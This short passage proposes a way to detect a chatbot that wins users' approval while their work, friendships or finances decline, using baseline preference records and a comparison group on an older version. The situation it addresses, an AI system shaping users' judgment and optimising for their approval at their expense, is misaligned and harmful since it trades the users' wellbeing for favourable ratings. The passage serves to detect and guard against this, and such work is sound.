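Even a user's considered judgment isn't reliable if months of using the chatbot have shaped it. Developers could record what users say they want before they start using the chatbot, and keep a comparison group on an older version. If users of the new version become much happier with it while their work, friendships or finances get worse than the comparison group's, developers should stop training on their approval, even if it is sincere.
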